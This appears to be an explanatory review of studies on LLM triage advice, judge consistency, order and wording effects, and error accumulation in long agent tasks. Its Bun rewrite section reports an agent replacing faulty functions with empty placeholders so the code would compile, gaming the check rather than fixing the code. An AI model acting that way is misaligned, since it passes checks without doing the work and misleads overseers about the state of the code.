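| Correct advice | Responses | Tool gave the correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

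The tool under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies, or 52%, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the people who could have stayed at home, mostly by suggesting an appointment, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% figure rests on very few cases. Its 64 emergency prompts are variations on four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the tool got all 128 responses right. Including these lowers its miss rate to 17%, but this isn't a real-world rate either, because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer adds that the variations hardly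 changed the tool's answers, so the 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests.

The explanations that came with the wrong answers are more informative. In the asthma case, the tool called a raised carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised waiting. It identified the danger sign but did not treat it as a reason to go to hospital.

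### Reassuring friends and normal blood tests

Some prompts included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, where the doctors had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency, these remarks multiplied the odds that the tool would change its advice by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

The figure of 11.7 makes the change sound larger than it was. The share of responses that differed from the tool's usual advice for the case rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a remark was present. Calculated directly from these percentages, the odds rose about 4.5-fold, while the figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. Some remarks were false alarms and others were false reassurance, and of the 40 changes in advice, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 were not. With a remark present, 30 of the 32 changed answers were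 still medically acceptable. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect. The study shows that a bystander's opinion can sway the tool in borderline cases, but it doesn't show that people who play down symptoms often stop it from recognising an emergency.

More worryingly, normal test results could suppress ChatGPT Health's crisis helpline banner. When a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses if the prompt gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 if it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared no more reliably for patients who had a method in mind.

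The tool's stated confidence wouldn't have helped anyone find its mistakes. It averaged 79% when the advice was right and 76% when it was wrong, according to the *Peer Review File*, and even this small difference arose because some cases were easier than others. Among responses to the same case, more confident advice was no more likely to be right.

### Did the exam format cause the failures?

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the tool to pick a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. Few people talk to a chatbot this way. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the failure came from this format (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*).

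The researchers first tested five leading models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the cases were written like messages from patients than when the cases were in the exam format. An early version of the paper concluded that the exam format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures.

But that comparison changed several things at once. The patients' messages left out measurements, and the instructions changed along with the form of the answer. In a second experiment, the team gave six models the original 60 descriptions and varied the wording and the form of the answer separately.

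| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient would write it | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |
| As a patient would write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, forcing the models to choose a letter did not lower their scores, and with patient-style wording it raised them considerably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim that models triage better in natural conversation.

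Much of the apparent failure in free text comes from the scoring. A typical reply advised a diabetic patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models acting as judges had to assign each reply to one of the four levels, and they scored this one as "within 24–48 hours". Every under-triaged emergency in the 50% figure received that score. Across all cases, 60% of the free-text replies made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or watch for, and 37% included a question, which the patient couldn't answer because each test ended after one reply.

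The objection therefore weakens the 52% figure as a general measure of how models handle emergencies, but it doesn't account for all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the description of ketoacidosis included laboratory results, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in all 42 runs, whatever the format. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 5 of 16. Four of those five responses concerned Black patients. Race had no significant effect across the whole study, but the study was too small to rule out an effect.

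The asthma case is less clear. When the description gave only symptoms, most responses in every format rated the case below "emergency," but the doctor who reviewed the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Most of the emergencies ChatGPT Health was recorded as missing therefore depend on a label that doctors dispute.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results have limits too. They tested the underlying models, not the ChatGPT Health product, and only one doctor validated the rewritten cases. The models also wrote a new response for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

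### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

A tool that sends too few people to hospital may be bad at recognizing emergencies, or it may recognize them but set its threshold for referring them too high. Better medical training would address the first problem, and the tool's operator can address the second by changing the threshold. A test that records only the final advice doesn't show which problem the tool has.

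Yamin and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University separated them by asking two questions in different conversations. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. The other asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They put both questions to six models, each at three reasoning settings, using Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases.

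The two sets of answers show how heavily a model weighs one harm against the other. Suppose a model's answer is yes whenever its own estimate is above 20% and no otherwise. Setting 1/(1 + r) equal to 0.2 gives r = 4, so the model behaves as though a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Real answers don't follow such an exact cutoff, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to find the value of r that best matched each model's choices.

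The main analysis of accuracy used 64 emergency prompts and 512 non-emergency prompts. It left out 384 prompts for which the doctors couldn't decide between the emergency department and a doctor's visit within 48 hours. The models' AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99, so they nearly always gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency.

These figures also rest on the four asthma and ketoacidosis descriptions, repeated 16 times with small changes. A more convincing analysis added the textbook cases and counted the undecided ones as emergencies, for a total of 640 emergencies and 608 other cases. The models at high reasoning had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94 in that analysis, so they still ranked most cases well.

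Their decisions differed much more than their rankings. When no priority was stated, the models that Yamin and colleagues compared with ChatGPT Health caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in the main analysis and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily.

The cost ratios recovered from the models also varied, from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and could change when the same model used a different amount of reasoning. A model that has to say yes or no must draw the line somewhere, so an operator who doesn't specify where accepts whatever line the model uses.

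### The bill at five to one

At a cost ratio of five, we can total the harm from the errors in the main analysis, counting one unnecessary trip to hospital as one unit. We compare this total with Claude Fable 5's. Yamin and colleagues report the other models' results, including Claude's, as ranges, so the table shows Claude's best and worst possible totals.

| | ChatGPT Health | Claude Fable 5, at best | Claude Fable 5, at worst |
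|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, of 64 | 33 | 0 | 4 |
| Unnecessary trips, of 512 | 51 | 61 | 143 |
| Total errors | 84 | 61 | 147 |
| Total cost at 5:1 | 216 | 61 | 163 |

Even in the worst case, Claude would do less harm than ChatGPT Health, although it would make 63 more errors. Someone who looked only at accuracy would then choose ChatGPT Health, which missed half the emergencies. In this worst case, Claude does less harm whenever a missed emergency is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Sending nobody to hospital would cause 320 units of harm, and sending everybody would cause 512.

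The models also answered different questions. ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency, while Claude answered yes or no. The form of the answer affects triage results, so this may explain some of the difference between the models' results.

The result also depends on how common emergencies are. One in nine of these prompts describes an emergency, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health probably don't have one. If only 10 of every 1,000 users did, and the error rates stayed the same, ChatGPT Health's errors would do about 125 units of harm at 5:1, and Claude's between 119 and 280. Most of that harm would come from unnecessary trips to hospital, because so few users would have an emergency. At the top of its range, Claude would do less harm than ChatGPT Health only if a missed emergency were more than about 39 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

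That may well be the right ratio when the emergency can be fatal. The ratio of five is an example, not a medical standard. Anyone choosing a ratio for actual use should work out how many missed emergencies and unnecessary trips it would produce among their own patients. The threshold formula doesn't change when emergencies are rare, provided the model's probabilities reflect how rare they are.

### Telling the model which error is worse

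Yamin and colleagues then stated the priority in the prompt. In one version, a missed emergency carried a penalty of 10, an unnecessary visit carried a penalty of 1, and the model had to choose the option with the lower expected penalty. They tried seven ratios between the two penalties, from 1:100 to 100:1.

Capable models generally responded as intended. GPT-5-mini with reasoning, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, with no increase in unnecessary trips. In the larger set of cases, it caught roughly 30% more, with slightly more unnecessary trips.

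Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the tool's under-triage to its priorities, but a different threshold can't be the whole explanation. Lowering a threshold normally sends more people to hospital, both those with emergencies and those without, so catching many more emergencies without adding unnecessary trips suggests that something else was also wrong. They acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same rate of unnecessary trips. They raise the possibility that the tool did not consistently apply any single ratio between the harm of a missed emergency and the harm of an unnecessary trip.

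Nobody can now check this directly, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions or exact settings. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced a new product, Health in ChatGPT, so the January results may not describe what people use today.

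Models also differ in how closely they follow a stated priority:

- GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their behaviour when they ran with little or no reasoning.
- Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt asked for an extreme ratio such as 100:1.

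An operator should therefore run the same cases with several ratios and check whether the share of patients sent to hospital changes. If it doesn't, the sentence about priorities in the prompt has no effect.

The alternative is to ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the threshold. If a missed emergency counts as five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the software would send everyone above 17% to emergency care. But most of the models were poorly calibrated, so a model's 17% may not mean a 17% chance of an emergency. If a hospital reviews past cases and finds that 17% of the patients the model rates at 8% needed emergency care, the software should send everyone rated 8% or higher. This works only if the model ranks patients well, and the hospital has to repeat the check when the model or its patients change. The past cases also need to include a wide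 range of real emergencies, since a threshold fitted to asthma and ketoacidosis may be wrong for heart attacks. Hospitals can use similar arithmetic to decide when a model should pass a case to a person.

Other instructions can help too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant gave the correct level of urgency 90.0% of the time, the highest score in their paper, but they ran this test only once.

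### When members of the public describe the problem

Stating how much worse one error is than the other doesn't help if the model's probability is wrong because the patient left something out. The cases described so far were written or checked by doctors, who know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, also in *Nature Medicine*) tested what happens when ordinary people ask the questions.

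Researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
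|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people without a model chose the right care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Even when given the full scenario, the models were much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right level of care. Part of this gap comes from the marking, because a model earned a point for naming just one relevant condition but had to match the level of care exactly. Still, a model that names a relevant condition can easily recommend the wrong care.

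Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many people then left it out of their final answer. On average, a model suggested about two conditions, and only a third of the suggestions were correct, so the person had to work out which to believe. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

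These models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their advice is still not reliable enough for emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded study from November 2026, found that three newer models answered many questions about breathing problems well, and that GPT-5.5 did best. But all three under-triaged some patients and made major safety errors, particularly in high-risk cases. The study concludes that such models should not decide emergency triage by themselves.

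*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a hospital doctor's commentary on the two *Nature Medicine* studies, goes further and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at all. That is sensible for anyone who can reach a nurse or doctor quickly. The evidence for this advice is weaker for people who would otherwise use a search engine, because in Bean and colleagues' study, search engine users chose the right care no more often than chatbot users did.

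A triage tool for the public should ask for missing facts before it applies any threshold. For example, it could ask someone with diabetes for a glucose reading, and tell them to go to hospital if they feel ill and can't take one. Doctors have long relied on questioning patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

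Developers need to test those conversations with real people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated results also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

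## Whether the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed

Doctors disagree about the right answer to some triage cases, and nobody can look up which of two essays is better or which applicant deserves an interview. A tester can still check a model's judgement in such cases by changing something that should not matter and measuring the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the verdict changes.

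Someone has to decide beforehand what should not matter. A customer's name has no bearing on a refund, but the date of purchase does. Six changes are useful for most decisions:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Send the same complaint twice |
| Reorder the options | List "deny" before "refund" |
| Rename the options | Call them A and B |
| Reword the case | Write "one in ten fails" instead of "nine in ten work" |
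| Swap a name or group | Change an applicant's first name |
| Add an irrelevant opinion | Add "my brother thinks you'll refuse" |

### Repeating the request

The tester first repeats the same requests unchanged, because a model can answer identical requests differently, and some verdicts will therefore flip whatever the tester changes. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev, the typed decision model described earlier, picked the winner in pairs of items. When Jev received 493 of these requests again unchanged, 1.4% of its verdicts changed. Reversing the order of the pair changed 8.8% of verdicts in one set of comparisons and 8.5% in another, so most of those flips came from the order.

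The flips matter less when many verdicts are combined. Scores calculated from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982, because each score draws on many comparisons and the flips largely cancel out. But when a person's case depends on a single verdict, a flip changes the outcome.

Jev leaned towards the second item in one set and barely leaned either way in the other, although its maker says it leans towards the first. A flip rate measured on one question may therefore not hold for another.

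### One hundred cases in both orders

Suppose a model picks the better of two bids in 100 cases, then does so again with the bids in reverse order, and 14 verdicts flip. If one bid in each pair really is better, every flipped case has one right verdict and one wrong one. At least 14 of the 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, and the model's accuracy cannot be higher than 93%. For any choice between two options,

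accuracy ≤ 1 − (flip rate ÷ 2)

The test sets almost no lower limit on accuracy. The 86 stable verdicts could all be right or all be wrong, and if they were all wrong, accuracy would be 7%. If ten of them are wrong, the model gives 76 × 2 + 14 = 166 right verdicts out of 200, an accuracy of 83%. Finding the actual accuracy requires cases with known answers.

The direction of the flips matters too. If the model chose whichever bid came first in 12 of the 14 flipped cases, it probably leans towards the first option, since chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. If the flips divide seven and seven, the model has no overall lean, but 14 verdicts still depend on the order of the bids.

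With only 100 cases, the flip rate is also uncertain. If 14 verdicts flip, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%.

### Models that grade other models' work

Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible. The table shows results for five of them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. The accuracy figures exclude ties.

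| Judge | Items on which repeats matched the majority verdict | Verdicts that flipped with the order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.6% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.6% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.9% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98.7% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was about as consistent as the two best judges when the same request was repeated, but more than a third of its verdicts depended on which answer came first. A test that only repeated requests would have missed this order effect.

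A judge's average preference for the first or second answer can also hide how often the order changes its verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons, Kimi K2.5 chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, but 9.5% of its verdicts flipped when the order changed. Harder material can raise the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of items in MT-Bench and 25.3% in the harder JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, answer length had a negligible correlation with the verdicts of all 21 judges, which gives almost no support to the well-known worry that judges favour longer answers.

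Reasoning does not remove the problem. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a serious flaw added. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their choice on 14% of the pairs when the order of the plans changed, Claude Opus 4.7 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 47%. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary plans, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy.

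When a model was right in only one order, its correct answer was rarely a lucky guess. In 92% of such cases for Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoning for the correct answer identified the planted flaw. With the order reversed, a model could defend the same flaw. One model called leaving failures out of the results "a red flag", then praised the same choice when the plans changed places.

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on about 43% of the pairs and wrong in both on about 10%, so roughly one in five of its stable verdicts was wrong. Faulty test items may explain some of these errors, since human reviewers' checks suggest that only 86% of the pairs are valid. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs.

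Having the model score each plan separately avoids order effects, but in a sample of 1,000 pairs it made every model less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points. More reasoning raised accuracy for every model whose reasoning effort could be adjusted, though with diminishing returns. For a choice between two options, it is safer to ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as "undecided", though this requires a second request.

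### Models that buy for a customer

The order of products on a shopping page can change which one a model buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop on a mock website that randomly varied each product's position, price and ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

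In the study, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

These models are no longer current, but the problem persists in newer ones. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in a later poster on the same project, and still report position effects that differ from model to model. A shop therefore cannot find one layout that is neutral for every model.

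The order in which offers arrive can matter more than the order of a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which models ordered meals and hired contractors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. But all the models tested chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives a moment later. Software can prevent this by collecting offers for a fixed time and then showing them to the model together, in random order.

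Order also affects people, sometimes more than it affects models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. Models and people were both less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the effect was smaller for the models. Position affected the models' final choices mainly at low reasoning effort. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people choosing songs from a randomly ordered list were more influenced by position than the models were. Replacing a person with a model may therefore reduce order effects. But if many customers use the same model, they share its bias, and one seller can gain from all of them at once.

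### Renaming the options

A typed decision model usually receives each option as a short name with a definition. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models follow the name or the definition. In one question, "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run" and "no" meant "No human attention is warranted". The researchers swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions would now answer "no" where it had answered "yes". They counted a verdict as flipped if the model chose a different definition after the swap.

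| Model | Flipped, options named yes/no | Flipped, options named 0/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 76.9% | 6.5% |
| Jev | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Open-Jev | 19.5% | 3.6% |

Laya mostly followed the names. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.23, so it ranked most cases the wrong way round, and changing the threshold could not have fixed this.

This is a harsh test, because no sensible designer would let "yes" mean that nothing needs attention, and a hurried person might well make the same mistake. Open-Jev's lower flip rate does not show that it reads definitions more carefully. A model that favours one definition whatever the case will also seldom flip, and Open-Jev's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, was only about 60% even before the exchange. When the options were named A and B, 26% of its verdicts flipped.

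Sun and colleagues recommend giving options neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions. On Laya's yes/no questions, this lowered accuracy by only a few points. But on questions with three to 16 options, replacing the original names with letters changed 52% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56% to 28%. It is therefore safer to choose names that agree with their definitions, then try a few alternatives on real cases.

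*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found the effect at least as strong in an ordinary language model, a Qwen model that scored the same options. Changing only how the options were written into the input could remove the effect from a typed decision model.

### Rewording the case

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models two products matched on price, ratings and specifications. They described the same return rate in two ways, saying that nine in ten buyers keep one product and that one in ten returns the other. They then raised the price of the product with the favourable wording until the models chose it only half the time.

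The price increase needed to cancel a cue measures how strong its effect is, which a flip rate cannot do once nearly every verdict flips. For six of the cues tested, models chose the option with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The "nine in ten" wording required one of the largest increases in the study, although it added no information. The main tests used older models, such as GPT-4o.

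Wording can also affect decisions about people. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of invented university applicants in which GPT-4 admitted 78.0% when the prompt was framed around rejecting candidates and 37.5% when it was framed around admitting them. GPT-4 is now very old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Employers should still test the wording of a screening prompt before using it, because two recruiters with the same standards could get very different shortlists if one asked "Should we reject this person?" and the other asked "Should we interview this person?"

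### Swapping an applicant's name

To test a model that screens job applicants, an employer can submit each application twice, changing only the name. If it submits 400 applications under a typical man's name and again under a typical woman's name, and 24 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 6%. That rate does not show whether either group is worse off. If the application passes only under the man's name in 18 of the 24 cases and only under the woman's in six, the men's pass rate is three percentage points higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. If the cases split 12 and 12, the test gives no evidence of bias by sex, but those 24 verdicts are still unstable.

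The number of applications matters as much as the method. A three-percentage-point difference would amount to less than one application in a trial of 20, so a small trial in which no verdict changes is weak evidence of fairness. The comparison of patients' race in the ChatGPT Health study had the same weakness.

A name is also only one sign of which group an applicant belongs to. Schools, clubs and gaps in employment can reveal it too, so the test should vary those that have no bearing on the job. Even a model that passes may be unfair. If it rejects everyone with a two-year career break, changing the name on such an application won't change the result, but the model will reject more women than men if more women have taken such breaks. A name swap cannot detect this, so the employer also has to compare the share of each group that the model accepts and ask whether the rule predicts good work.

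### Adding an opinion

A remark that contains no new facts can still sway a model. In borderline cases, for example, a friend's reassurance changed triage advice. The size of the effect differs greatly between models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing view, in models that can search. The effect was 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the study detected none in Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

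A tester should try opinions on both sides. If "I think this claim is genuine" and "I think this claim is fraudulent" move the verdict in opposite directions, the model is deferring to the speaker. If both make the verdict stricter, the model may be reacting to the mention of fraud. When an opinion is irrelevant to the decision, such as a manager's preference between two answers the model is grading, the simplest remedy is to leave it out of the prompt.

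## When a whole task is handed over

When a model carries out a whole task, a bad choice early on can spoil everything that follows, whereas an unstable verdict on a single question spoils only one case. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses the next action, repeating this until it stops. Developers call a model that carries out tasks this way an **agent**. Anyone who hands it a task delegates all these choices and usually sees only the end product.

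### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose every step has the same probability p of being right, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. Then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%, although few people would notice the improvement on single questions, where it means nine fewer errors per thousand answers.

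Real tasks often break these assumptions. Errors may be concentrated in a few hard tasks. An agent that makes no mistakes on 90 of 100 tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the other ten still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it completes 90% of the tasks. Agents can also notice and fix mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

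The number of steps also depends on the model. In *Delegent* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol took 84 turns per coding task, editing, testing and fixing in a loop, while Claude Opus 5.5 planned first and took 18. Many of Sol's turns were tests and repairs that lower the risk, so the formula overstates how much riskier 84 turns are than 18.

An early mistake is harder to repair when it misleads the agent about everything that follows. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) warn in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an agent that picks the wrong tool early can end up highly confident in a completely wrong result.

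### Equal on single steps, unequal on whole tasks

System1-Arena tests models on both single steps and whole tasks. For the single steps, Chen and colleagues took 3,481 moments from recorded agent runs and asked the models questions such as which action should come next or whether the task was complete. For the whole tasks, they ran the models through full episodes in 127 simulated environments, including web shopping, customer service, coding and games. The models chose each action from a list.

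| Model | Single-step accuracy | Single-step questions without an answer | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.8% | 0.3% | 24.7% |

Three models tied at 67.8% on single steps but succeeded in 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of episodes. They tied partly because the scoring counted missing answers as wrong. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Jev were right on roughly 78% of the questions they answered, so they were probably better than Qwen3.5-9B at single steps. But missing answers can't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b, which answered almost every question and scored two points lower than Qwen3.5-9B on single steps, yet completed more than four times as many episodes.

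Chen and colleagues offer accumulating errors as one possible explanation. Each single-step question starts from a recorded situation, whereas in an episode the model has to continue from the situation its own mistakes have created. However, simply multiplying the success rates of the steps fits these results poorly. At 67.8% per step, it gives a success rate of 2% for ten steps, and it gives the observed 26.5% only for tasks of three or four steps. Most of the episodes were probably longer, so the better models must have recovered from some of their errors, or the episodes had easier steps than the single-step questions.

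We can also infer little about the strongest models from these success rates, because Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on the episodes.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Current agents finish some very long tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the job took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. The work produced 6,502 separately saved changes. If each change had a 99% chance of being right and nobody fixed the wrong ones, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

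The first full draft did not work at all, but two kinds of automatic check made it possible to repair. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's system divided them among the agents. Bun's existing test suite makes a million checks on how Bun behaves. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version after the whole suite passed on all six types of system that Bun supports.

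Checks like these find errors without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work, and the errors can then be repaired instead of ruining the task. But an agent can pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then told separate reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to excuse a workaround. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and they also found serious memory errors in code that had compiled.

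A person supervised the work throughout. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, agents sharing the same files ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner had to forbid those commands.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Some outside evidence supports the claim that Anthropic already uses the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy and found a Bun version number newer than any official release.

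### Documents damaged by repeated editing

Most office documents have no compiler or test suite. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and music notation. The test, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense type, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

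Software compares the contents of the two versions. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |

These three models, the best in the test, damaged about 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the total loss came from severe failures, which Laban and colleagues define as single round trips that lower the score by at least ten points. A document can therefore come through several edits almost unharmed and then lose a large part of its content in the next one.

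A short trial poorly predicts how a model will do on a long job. After two edits, GPT 5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%, but they ended at 48.3% and 64.1% respectively. The damage is also hard to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the leading ones mostly altered it, so the document may still look complete.

Scores depended heavily on the type and size of the document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Giving the model basic tools for editing files and running code lowered its score in the main test from 71.5% to 68.3%.

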